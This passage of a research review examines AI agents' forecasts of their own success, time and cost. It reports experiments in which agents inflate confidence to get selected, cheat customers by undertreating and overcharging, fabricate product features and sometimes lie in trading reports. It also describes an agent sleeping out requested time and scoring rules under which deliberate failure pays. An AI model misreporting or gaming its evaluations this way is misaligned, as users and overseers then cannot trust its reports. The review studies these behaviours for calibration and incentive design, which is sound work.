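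The forecasts were still useful for ranking attempts. If a developer used them to choose one of a model's eight attempts, the improvement over a random pick would be 41% as large as with perfect hindsight.

Agents don't always overestimate their own performance. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out scientific analyses with published specialist models and predict their own scores. They expressed each error as a share of the gap between the specialist's score and what the language model could achieve alone. On the three tasks where the specialist was better than the language model, Qwen3.5-397B overestimated by 9% of the gap and Step-3.7-Flash by 7%, while Claude Sonnet 5 underestimated by 2%. However, an average this close to zero can also result from large overestimates and underestimates that cancel out.

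Telling the agents to verify their answers did not make these predictions more accurate, and in about three quarters of runs the agents checked only the format. Detailed task instructions sharply reduced the prediction error, as did a tool that scored the answer on request and so gave the agent the number it had to predict.

In the preliminary study where agents rebuilt existing programs, Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated its work, giving itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50. But Opus 5's actual scores were typically about 97, so it had little room to overrate itself. On one program where both models did badly, each gave itself around 70, when the actual scores were 7 and 14.5.

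An agent that puts its chance of success at about 80% on every task appears underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which leading agents already did well, and SWE-bench Pro is also hard, so these overestimates are probably larger than they would be on everyday work. A developer therefore can't correct an agent's forecasts for ordinary repairs by subtracting 21 points.

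### Overconfidence or overpromising

An agent can predict a 77% chance of success and succeed 22% of the time, but overconfidence doesn't look like a response to the stakes in either of two studies. The models that reviewed patches for Kaddour and colleagues had no work to win by giving high estimates, and Barkan and colleagues' models lost money by being overconfident.

Training that favoured confident answers could still have caused the overconfidence, and the stakes test would not detect this. Cole and colleagues mention a related possibility, that agents rewarded for passing tests they can see learn to fit those tests, but did not investigate it. None of these experiments compared a model before and after such training, so they can't distinguish a trained habit from a lack of information about its own abilities.

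High baseline confidence also makes overpromising harder to detect in the stakes test. If a model already forecasts a 99% chance of success, its forecast can hardly rise when a contract depends on it, so a researcher might find no change and wrongly conclude that stakes don't affect its forecasts. Padding would be easier to detect in the same model because its forecasts have plenty of room to fall.

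## Experiments that attach stakes to AI agents' reports

Zhou and colleagues' experiment with stated confidence is the most direct test so far of attaching stakes to AI agents' reports. Others have run related experiments with auction bids, trading positions, product claims and bills.

### Confidence that decides who gets selected

Six agents searched for documents relevant to each of 200 queries, and a coordinator used only the two that reported the highest confidence. Two of the six ran on Qwen3-4B, two on Qwen3-8B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent first chose its documents and stated its confidence that they were relevant. With those answers fixed, the same model then gave a final confidence under three conditions: no payoff, a reward for being selected, and that reward plus a Brier score.

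When only selection counted, the models' average confidence was 21.8 percentage points higher than in the neutral repeat (95% confidence interval 19.6 to 24.9). Adding the Brier score cut the rise to 7.0 points. But the coordinator is concerned with which agents pass the cutoff. Of the agents whose first confidence was too low for selection, 51.6% still raised it enough to pass when the Brier score was added, compared with 95.8% without it.

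The neutral repeat was necessary because asking the models again with nothing at stake changed their answers by 18.5 points on average. However, it did not move any of the low-ranked agents over the cutoff.

The models don't seem to have worked out which report would score highest. Selection added 1 to an agent's score, and the Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so almost any exaggeration that won selection raised the total. Zhou and colleagues also had a program choose the highest-scoring report for each agent. When only selection counted, its reports differed from the agents' first confidence by an average of 36.1 points, and adding the Brier score lowered this only to 35.4. The same change lowered the models' average difference from 38.7 points to 22.5. The models probably reacted to the mention of accuracy, regardless of how much accuracy affected their score.

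A developer can't rely on this restraint if the model can calculate its expected payoffs. In another test, the models could call a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report, without marking the best one. With selection and a Brier score at stake, 75.3% of the low-ranked agents now passed the cutoff. The tool may not explain the whole increase, because these models also saw the other agents' reports. Zhou and colleagues do not mention showing those reports to the models without the tool.

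With the same tool, the models became almost perfectly honest under two rules that make honesty the best strategy. Boutilier's deduction cancels the benefit of being selected, and audited pivot scoring also penalizes agents for displacing others.

| How the model reported | Average distance from first confidence | Low-ranked agents that passed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, no payoff | 18.5 points | 0% |
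| Unaided, selection | 38.7 points | 95.8% |
| Unaided, selection and Brier score | 22.5 points | 51.6% |
| With the tool, selection and Brier score | 32.5 points | 75.3% |
| With the tool, Boutilier's deduction | 0.7 points | 2.1% |
| With the tool, audited pivot scoring | 1.4 points | 0.8% |

The last two rows are less reassuring than they look because the prompt included the model's first confidence, which had the highest payoff in the tool's list. The model only had to find the largest entry. The researchers did not test either rule on unaided models, so nobody knows yet whether a model that only reads about the deduction would stop exaggerating.

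Both rules also work much less well when the coordinator misjudges what selection is worth to the agent. In simulations with the program that picks the best-paying report, a 5% error meant that the coordinator made the same selection as under honest reporting on 46.5% of queries with pivot scoring and on only about 15% with the deduction. A developer who has to guess the value could easily be off by more than 5%. When the coordinator checked only a tenth of the answers, the variance of the payments rose to 15 times its level under full checking, and the coordinator checked nobody in more than half of the rounds.

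Exaggeration can do a lot of damage. In another simulation, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 faulty databases and competed for two places. The selected pair succeeded 90.7% of the time under pivot scoring, where the program reported honestly, and 50% of the time when only selection counted.

Honest reports can still be poor forecasts. In the search experiment, the agents' first confidences had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 an agent would have scored by always saying 50%. Boutilier's deduction brought the models back to their first confidences, so they scored 0.412. A procedure in which agents deliberate about their confidence improved the score to 0.198, but the coordinator then chose worse documents. Its selections fell from 0.453 to 0.364, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. The agents had become better calibrated overall, but no better at showing which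 of them had found the right documents.

A well-calibrated model can have more room to exaggerate than an overconfident one, because a model that already reports 95% confidence in a bad answer can't go much higher. DeepSeek's first confidences were far more accurate than those of the Qwen models, yet in the simulations with selection and a Brier score, the report that earned the highest reward was 67 points away from DeepSeek's first confidence and only about 20 points from Qwen's.

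### Keeping the confident outputs

If somebody keeps exaggerated outputs and discards the rest, exaggeration can arise even when the agent doesn't respond to incentives. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* tests this in an experiment with 540 combinations of settings.

The researchers had a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, answer 100 arithmetic, factual and programming questions 160 times each. They calculated a confidence for every answer from the model's token probabilities. They could not use the model's stated confidence, because in an earlier run it was 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest.

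The selector kept the answer with the lowest Brier score after subtracting a bonus for reaching a confidence threshold. Suppose the model gives two wrong answers, one with 60% confidence and one with 72%. Their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.52, so a selector using only the Brier score would keep the first. If confidence of at least 70% earns a bonus of 0.25, the second answer's adjusted score is 0.27, and the selector keeps it instead.

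The researchers varied the size of the bonus, the threshold and the number of answers to choose from. With 32 answers, a bonus with four times the weight of accuracy made the average Brier score 41% worse than no bonus. On questions the model usually got wrong, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence between 70% and 80% when the threshold was 70%. The share was 18.6% without selection and 19.2% with random selection. The experiment's five predictions all held for this model and two others, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B.

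The model wrote every answer before the bonus was applied and was never told about it, so the experiment is no evidence that a model wants approval or would exaggerate to get it. It does show that an ordinary model's answers vary enough in confidence for selection to produce exaggeration. Given that variation, exaggeration is almost inevitable, because a bonus for reaching 70% can only favour answers that reach it. A developer's supplier could get the same effect from an honest agent by sampling ten quotes and submitting the one most likely to win.

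Some of the confirmed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Without a bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the average Brier score, but the selector knew which answers were right. Confidence was much more inflated on hard questions than on easy ones, but the gap was just as clear when the researchers picked answers at random, so it came from the model's usual overconfidence. The cluster just above the threshold depends on the selection rule. When the researchers switched to a rule that favoured higher confidence among the answers that passed, the cluster disappeared at thresholds of 50% and 70%, because the selected confidences moved further up.

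### Where models mostly told the truth

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, used an auction in which bidding honestly is the best strategy. Three agents submit secret bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A winner can't lower the price by bidding less, and a bidder who offers more than the item is worth to it risks winning at a loss.

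The highest-valuing bidder valued the item at 90. It bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions when the agents ran on Llama-4-scout, but in only 1 of 30 when they ran on the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that agents may not be honest even when the rule makes honesty optimal.

The smaller model's inaccuracy probably cost it nothing, though. If the next bidder valued the item at 65 and bid about that much, every bid from 75 to 100 won at the same price. The model's bids fell both above and below the true value and averaged less than 1 below it, which looks more like random error than strategy. Llama-4-scout's perfect record is also hard to interpret, because a model that copies its valuation into its bid would be truthful in any auction. Testing whether the same agents stay truthful when they could gain by bidding low would require an auction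 where winners pay their own bids.

Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, varied whether agents could gain from a false report. They simulated a trading firm in which a founder, a manager and two traders all ran on Llama-3.3-70B. In each of ten rounds, the traders took positions and reported them to the manager, who couldn't see the real ones. In one version, a fixed rule set the traders' budgets according to what they had really done, so lying gained them nothing. In the other, the manager read the reports and divided the capital between the traders.

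The traders made 23 false reports out of 1,200 when lying was pointless, and only 4 out of 1,200 when it might have won them capital. If stakes simply encouraged lying, the opposite would be expected, but the traders may not have known they had much to gain. Three of the four false reports came before a division of capital, and the traders who made them lost a little on average. Zhang and colleagues consider these cases too few to explain the traders' honesty.

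The traders may not have felt much pressure either. The researchers gave instructions about competition only to the founder. At the highest level, the founder was told to say that whoever came last would lose capital every round. But only 0.3% of the manager's messages to the traders contained explicit threats to take capital away.

Competition did affect how often the traders withheld information. Each trader privately received a market tip and could share it with the other. Under the fixed budget rule, traders withheld useful tips 1.7% of the time without pressure and 6.1% with it. When the manager controlled the capital, the rates were 3.3% and 4.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent asked for an estimate could likewise say only literally true things but leave out a risk it has noticed, and checking only the estimate would not reveal the omission.

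*On humans and AI* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a dilemma about honest reporting. Participants played a chief financial officer whose company had been publishing biased figures. Investors knew about the bias and corrected for it, so switching to unbiased figures might mislead them for a while. The models preferred truthful reporting more strongly than people did, and they followed the institution's ethical guidance more consistently. People became more indecisive under pressure from management.

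The same dilemma could arise with estimates. Suppose a developer has learned that an agent's forecasts are three times too long, so she divides them by three. If the agent starts reporting its real expectation of 40 minutes without telling her about the change, she will plan for 13. The study is good evidence that models lean towards literal truth when a question presents honesty as an ethical choice, but weaker evidence about an agent bidding for work, where the prompt may not suggest that ethics is involved.

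### Sellers with something to gain

The clearest dishonesty comes from experiments in which models sell things. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied services such as car repairs, where customers can't judge what they need. The four sellers and four customers all ran on GPT-5.1. Each customer has either a big problem or a small one, both equally likely, and only the seller can tell which. A big treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a small treatment costs 2 and solves only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, who has to pay whether or not the treatment works.

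A seller can cheat by giving a small treatment for a big problem, or by charging for a big treatment after giving a small one. A coding agent could likewise sell a quick patch when a rewrite was needed, or bill for a rewrite after writing a patch.

The researchers ran 15 markets of 16 rounds under each set of conditions and compared them with an earlier experiment that used people. In some markets, customers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before, so sellers could build a reputation.

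| Seller | Undertreated, no reputation | Overcharged, no reputation | Undertreated, reputation | Overcharged, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 61.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, maximize own payoff | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 1.7% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1, maximize joint payoff | 6.4% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 7.0% |

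Without a stated goal, the model undertreated more often than people did, but it overcharged less often when it had no reputation to build. Adding one sentence about fairness or joint payoff to its instructions removed most of the cheating. The instructions mattered far more than the chance to build a reputation, which had no consistent effect.

The prompt probably encouraged the cheating. It labeled the participants "Player A" and "Player B", avoided moral language, and included instructions to find a strategy and plan ahead. A model could reasonably take this as a game in which exploiting the rules is acceptable. The near-100% rates are therefore a poor guide to what GPT-5.1 would do for a real customer, but they show that it can find the profitable lie and use it round after round.

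Customers can't count on a seller to add the sentence that makes its agent honest. When nothing prevented overcharging, seller agents told to maximize the joint payoff set prices so low that they lost money on average, which a company could afford only if someone else covered the loss.

The customers made things worse by paying attention to price and largely ignoring the sellers' incentives. When sellers maximized their own payoff and customers could recognise them, the four customers together earned 55 over the 16 rounds, less than the 102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. If a developer lets one agent hire others, a dishonest bidder could probably exploit it easily by offering a low price.

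When the treatment was visible, sellers had to charge for the one they gave. This ended overcharging but not undertreatment. AI sellers without a stated goal still gave the small treatment for nearly every big problem, whereas people did so 53% of the time without reputation and 36% with it. In single-round markets, Erlei and Meub also tested a rule that forced sellers to solve the problem. This made undertreatment impossible, but AI sellers without a stated goal still overcharged.

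### Penalties that arrive later

Reputation might work better if lying visibly reduced the seller's sales. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with models that wrote product listings for an online marketplace. The products came from real brand catalogues, and the model saw only some of each product's features. Any feature it added that the full catalogue entry didn't support counted as a fabrication.

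When the models competed, they fabricated between 63% and 80% of the features they added, even though the prompt told them to be honest. The researchers tried six wordings of that instruction on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Only a warning that described the loss of reputation helped much. When the prompt told models to win at all costs, this warning lowered fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini, but left Llama at 72% and Gemma at 81%.

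Some of the fabrication may be guesswork, since a model that sees an incomplete list of features may fill in plausible ones without intending to deceive. But guesswork can't explain all of it, because fabrication was negligible when a merchant's product had no close rivals and rose sharply when many merchants sold the same thing.

The marketplace in the experiment couldn't check claims, so it lowered a merchant's reputation when customers complained, and a lower reputation meant fewer sales. To find out what changed the models' behaviour, Yang and colleagues compared four groups:

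| Reputation penalty | Extra text in the prompt | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | none | comparison group |
| No | a general invitation to reflect | almost none |
| Yes | a general invitation to reflect | almost none |
| Yes | a note after each drop in reputation, about reputation and sales | large fall |

The note told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have hurt them, but did not mention honesty. When the merchant also kept the lesson in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Without memory, merchants began to fabricate again whenever their reputation recovered.

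Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the merchants lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying lost them sales. But the wording of the note may also explain the change. When the note appeared every round, merchants became honest even in the group with no penalty for lying, so the wording alone can make a merchant honest. No group received the original note on the same schedule without a penalty. The results do show convincingly that the penalty alone had little effect. The models didn't connect their lost sales with their false claims until something in the prompt drew their attention to the link.

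Models seem to distort their reports most when the prompt makes the gain plain, which could explain much of the difference between the traders and the sellers. GPT-5.1's instructions set out what each treatment cost and what the seller could charge, so the profitable lie was easy to find. The gain was also obvious in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where a higher number led directly to selection. Llama's traders, however, would have had to work out that a false position might bring them more capital. The experiments also differ in model, task and tone, so this is only a plausible reading.

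This means a developer can't reliably predict how honest an agent will be under an explicit incentive from how honest it is under a vague one. Warning an agent that it will lose future work if its quotes are inaccurate may also have little effect unless the agent later sees which jobs it lost because of which quotes.

### The missing experiment on time and cost

There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI agent is judged against its own estimate of time or cost. Nobody seems to have put a language model in the subordinate's place in the budgeting experiments with students, either. The experiments above reward agents for appearing more capable, describing a product more attractively or charging more after the work. None of them rewards padding, which is claiming beforehand to need more time or money than the agent expects to need. The evidence on overpromising is therefore fairly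 direct, at least for confidence, but padding by AI agents remains almost untested.

The budgeting experiment would be cheap to run because it involves no real work. A researcher could offer a model the trust contract, under which headquarters pays any request up to a limit, and compare its honesty score with the students'. The researcher could then vary whether the model states a cost or only makes an offer, and whether headquarters can refuse.

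It is hard to decide who should keep the extra money from a padded estimate, because a model can't spend it as a student can. The prompt therefore has to say what happens to the money. It could count towards the model's score, go to the company that operates the model, or return to headquarters unused. If the model padded its estimates equally in all three cases, its own stake would not explain the padding.

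An experiment with real work could borrow Zhou and colleagues' method of freezing everything before the stakes appear. An agent would inspect a software repair without changing anything, and the researcher would save the record. Fresh copies of the agent would continue from that record and estimate the time, the cost and the chance of success. The only difference between them would be a closing paragraph about how the developer will use the estimate:

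- She will use it only to plan her day.
- She will give the job to the agent with the lowest estimate.
- She will count the job as a success only if it works and stays within the estimate.

Comparing the three groups requires enough repetitions to detect padding of a realistic size. If repeated estimates for the same repair typically differ from their average by a factor of 1.5, about 80 estimates per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase. More repetitions won't remove the effects of wording, so the researcher would also need several versions of each closing paragraph, including some that describe the stakes in a flat tone and some that mention a contest with no reward.

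## What agents do once a time or budget is set

If an agent pads its estimate for the date repair from 40 minutes to 60 but stops after 40, the developer gets the other 20 minutes back. If it uses all 60, she loses the time and probably pays for more tokens. The harm from padding depends on whether the agent works longer because its estimate is longer. No published experiment seems to have tracked whether agents that pad their estimates then use the extra time, but researchers in several experiments have given agents a set time or budget and measured how they used it.

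### Working for a requested time

For each of AgentTime's 222 tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to "work on this task for a full" 20 minutes, or another chosen time. Each agent attempted each task three times in fresh sessions, and each requested time was typically four times the previous one. For example, the requested times for one science question were 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest request in the set was 60 hours. Agents could check a clock and stop at any time. A hidden cutoff ended only runs that reached twice the task's longest requested time.

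| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Stopped early | Ran late | Typical miss | Increase in running time for a request 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | factor of 1.2 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | factor of 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | factor of 2.9 | 1.9 times |

Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest requests. Fable usually ran over the shortest request for a task and stopped early on the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time.

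The last column compares runs of the same task to isolate how the agent responded to the requested time. Longer requests went to harder tasks, so an agent that ignored the requests would still have run longer on the long ones. In this same-task comparison, Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the request.

Fable responded much more to the requested time on open-ended work, where an agent can always find something else to improve. When asked to spend 10, 40 and 150 minutes on one programming-contest problem, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes. It used between 30% and 41% of the requested time in each case.

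Fable and Astra used different harnesses, so Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks, running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code. Their fitted figures imply that when the requested time was 16 times as long, Fable ran 1.2 times as long in its usual harness and 1.9 times as long in the other, while Astra ran about 13 and 9 times as long, respectively. The harness affected how much run time increased, but the model affected it far more. The swapped runs also went through a different provider, though a check on Fable suggested that this had little effect on how its run time changed with the requested time.

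Some of Fable's overruns happened because it tended to do most of its thinking before it looked at the clock, and then counted the requested time from that moment. On one chemistry question with a requested time of 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

### What the agents did with the extra time

An agent can finish on time without working the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs whose transcripts were clear enough to classify. In 14 of them, Astra appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

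The 14 runs in which Astra slept are 9% of the 158 reviewed, but that share understates how often it slept on longer jobs, because the 158 include short questions. Astra finished a task that required tools on time in 49 runs. It slept in 14 of these, re-checked its work in 24, and was still making progress near the end in only 11. Sol slept in 3 of 13 such runs. Fable rarely finished such tasks on time. It was still making progress near the end of all four runs in which it did, but four runs are too few to conclude much from.

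The extra time usually didn't improve the score. From a task's shortest requested time to its longest, typically 16 times as long, the score rose on 23% to 25% of tasks, depending on the agent. For Astra, it stayed the same on 64% and rose on 23%, so it must have fallen on about 13%. Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, and if luck alone can lower the score on 13% of tasks, it probably also explains some of the rises. However, many of the tasks are pass or fail, so an agent that already has the right answer can't improve its score by working longer.

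The prompt told these agents to work for a full period, and an agent that sleeps through the last ten minutes has at least followed the part of the instruction about time. The experiment shows that Astra can control how long it runs and will do so when asked. It doesn't show that Astra wants to hide slack, because the researchers set the time and Astra had no padded estimate to protect. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also warn against reading either sleeping or stopping early as an attempt to evade monitoring.

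The ability to keep to a set time still matters for anyone who judges agents by their estimates. Astra's forecasts of its own running time were typically off by a factor of 2.9, yet it could keep to a requested time within a factor of 1.2. An agent like this could build an excellent record of estimates by making its work take as long as it had predicted, even if it had little idea how long the work would otherwise take. Scoring agents on accuracy can reward them for stretching work to match an estimate, as in the earlier example of the job that needed 10 dollars and cost 26.

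### A limit without an instruction to use it

A better test of whether work expands is to give an agent a limit and let it decide when to stop. Cole and colleagues did this with their 26 engineering tasks, giving six models between 1/128 of the normal time limit and the full limit. For a task that normally allows eight hours, the shortest limit was under four minutes. The tasks have no pass mark, so an agent never gets a signal that its work is good enough.

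GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all of the allowed time under every limit. Claude Fable 5.2 stopped on its own after using 82% to 88% of the allowed time, and Claude Opus 5.5 after 60% to 75%, however long the limit was. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 92% of the shortest limit but only 56% of the full one, more like an agent that works until it has nothing left to try.

The effect of the time limit is clearest with Opus, which never ran out of time. On a task to design an electric aircraft, it worked for an average of about 1.2 hours with a four-hour limit, 2.5 with eight hours and 8.9 with sixteen. Most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours, so the shorter limit would not have cut them off. Opus had twelve test flights and spaced them out according to the time available. GLM-5.3 worked for 1.6 hours whether the limit was eight hours or sixteen.

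Opus scored 14 points more with the eight-hour limit than with the four-hour one, and another 11 points with sixteen hours, so the extra time was useful here. An agent may reasonably take a long limit as a sign that the developer wants thorough work, just as a person would. Stretching work to fill a limit is harmful only when the additional work isn't worth its cost, which depends on the task. When Cole and colleagues gave agents one more hour to improve finished work on two other tasks, the agents returned it unchanged only 3% of the time. Their scores rose by an average of half a point, which could easily be chance.

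Money budgets can have a similar effect with less to show for it. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, gave agents a budget and a list of priced actions, including a simple search for 18 units and a deep research tool for 260. They then varied the budget on 72 questions that a cheap search could answer:

| Model | Average spending, budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
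| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

All three models spent more with a larger budget, though spending grew more slowly than the budget. None of the questions required the deep research tool, but Gemini used it on 1% of them with the small budget and 19% with the large one. On 115 other questions that did require the tool, GPT-5.4 used it only three times in total, even with enough budget to pay for it twice on each question. The larger budgets therefore encouraged spending without improving the models' decisions about what to buy. Each model answered each question only once per budget, but spending rose in all three.

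Agents don't always use all the time and money they are given. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which agents could check their remaining tokens, computing budget and time at any moment. Both projects used less than half of their money for model calls. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The paper also mentions a benchmark on which people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Two projects are too few to establish a pattern, but these agents did not act like managers who spend this year's budget to protect next year's.

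### Enforcing a budget or announcing it

A developer who wants to limit spending can tell an agent about a cap, enforce the cap, or do both. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of telling and enforcing separately. They had an agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B repair each of 136 short Python functions four times under each of five conditions. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The only feedback after each attempt was the number of hidden tests the code had passed.

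In one condition, the prompt replaced the budget with an unrelated sentence saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change how a model behaves, so this condition works like a placebo in a drug trial.

| Condition | Functions repaired | Tokens per run | Tokens per successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no announcement | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
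| Cap announced but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Cap enforced silently | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap enforced, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap enforced and announced | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Silently enforcing the cap lowered the success rate by 20.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens per successful repair to about a twelfth. Most of the tokens saved were from runs that would have failed anyway. Without a cap, 136 of the 544 runs continued until they reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and these must account for most of the tokens. This fits what Lin and colleagues found about agents that keep using tokens on jobs they are unlikely to complete.

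Announcing the cap showed no benefit over adding an unrelated sentence. Compared with the silent cap, the announcement raised the share of functions the agent repaired by 4.4 percentage points (interval 0.7 to 8.1), while the unrelated sentence raised it by 7.2 points (4.0 to 10.5). The announcement's effect compared with that sentence was −2.8 points (−6.2 to +0.7). With a tighter cap that allowed only one attempt, it was −4.2 points (−8.1 to −0.2), so announcing a cap may do slight harm. A running count of the remaining tokens didn't help either. The agent repaired 58.0% of the functions with it and 58.7% with a neutral message instead.

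The most useful test of whether agents adjust their work to a stated limit is the condition in which the prompt gave a cap that nobody enforced. The agent used only 8% fewer tokens than with no cap, and in 121 runs it continued to the hidden safety limit, about 26 times the budget in its prompt. Even the 8% reduction may not be due to the budget, because the comparison did not include a prompt with a placebo sentence in place of the cap.

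The results cover one fairly small model and very short jobs. A cap of two attempts leaves an agent little to plan, and an agent that can't count its own tokens can't keep to a limit on them. Nabi and colleagues also tried only one unrelated sentence, and its mention of evaluations may have made the model more careful. The experiment is good evidence that announcing a tight cap achieves little for such agents, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of a generous budget, which is what a padded estimate produces.

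A smaller test had a similar result. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of showing agents, after every step, how many tokens they had used and how many remained. Agents succeeded 12 of 16 times with this notice and 14 of 24 times without it. The difference was not significant, though samples this small could hide a large effect. The enforced limit mattered much more. Under a low limit, one model passed 1 of 48 runs, and in 26 it handed in the empty template because it had used up its budget before writing anything.

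### Whose figure it is

Some AI agents work longer or spend more when they have more time or money, even when they aren't told to use it up, much as people's work can expand to fill a generous schedule. Nobody has yet observed the more damaging part of the human pattern, in which an agent pads its own estimate to get an easy target and then uses up the surplus. In all the experiments above, the researchers set the time limit or budget.

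The preliminary AgentTime study of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came close to testing whether agents adjust their work to match their own estimates, because the agents stated their estimates and then did the work in the same session. GPT-5.5 stopped after about a quarter of the time it had predicted, so it did not stretch its work to match its estimate. But it had no reason to, because nothing depended on whether the two times matched. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspected, but did not test, that stating an estimate might change how long an agent works, so they had agents estimate and work in separate sessions in later studies.

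*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained models to match their own estimates, although these were small models that solve maths problems, not agents that use tools. The model first writes down how many tokens it will need, then solves the problem. Training rewarded correct answers whose length was close to that budget, within 50% in one version. To discourage long answers, the reward was highest at the bottom of the permitted range. Under the paper's formula, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns 0.75 points if the model announced 1,000, but a full point if it announced 2,000. A penalty for excessive budgets applied only when the budget exceeded the length of the original model's correct answer.

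The model learned to match its budget to the length of its answers, but later in training it began to inflate the budget. This padding resulted from the scoring formula, without anyone suggesting it. The model did not use up the surplus because the formula also favoured short answers.

Users of this model can also enter a budget themselves, in the same place where the model would otherwise write its own. If the rest of the text is identical, nothing in it shows who entered the number, so the model will respond the same way in either case. For a useful comparison between budgets set by the agent and budgets set by somebody else, researchers have to include the source of the number in the text.

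For the date repair, a researcher could again start fresh copies of an agent from a saved record of its inspection. Suppose one copy estimates 60 minutes. The others would then do the repair after one of three messages:

- The developer has accepted your estimate of 60 minutes.
- The developer has set a target of 60 minutes.
- Please repair the function. (No time is mentioned.)

The two messages that give a figure would include the same explanation that the developer will compare the running time with that figure. The researcher would time every run externally and test saved versions of the code to find out when the repair first worked and how long the agent kept working afterwards.

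If agents ran equally long under both 60-minute messages, and longer than with no time mentioned, the number would be affecting how long they worked, regardless of who chose it. A developer could then limit the damage from padding by setting a shorter target herself. If agents ran longest when told the 60 minutes was their own estimate, they would be working to make that estimate look right. Repeating the runs without the sentence about comparing times would show whether they did this because they expected to be judged.

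## Training models to give calibrated estimates

A developer who can train a model may be able to improve its forecasts. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, so whether the forecasts improve depends on what the score rewards.

Developers who train models to reason usually score a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right still earns 0.1 points on average by guessing, and nothing by answering "I don't know". Its stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so it can report 100% every time without losing points.

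### A reward for admitting doubt

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty from the usual score. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A model with a true chance of success *p* that states it honestly expects to earn

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

A model that states its true chance of being right, *p*, earns *p*² points on average. At 80%, that is 0.64 points, compared with 0.60 for claiming 100%. Giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0% confidence earns exactly 0, which is never more than *p*².

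The logarithmic score doesn't have this property. With a logarithmic penalty of the same weight, an honest model expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

If a model has a 50% chance of success and reports it honestly, its expected reward is about −0.19. It would get 0 by failing on purpose and stating with certainty that it failed. Deliberate failure gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. A larger reward for correct answers lowers this threshold, but never to zero, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Developers can avoid this incentive to fail by preventing the model from stating confidences very close to 0% or 100%.

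*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes another safe way to use the logarithmic score. The model writes its answer first, and training then treats the answer as fixed and changes only how the model states its confidence. This would suit an agent that judges a finished repair, but it doesn't help with a forecast made before the work starts, because the agent can still spoil the repair after making the forecast.

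Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error |
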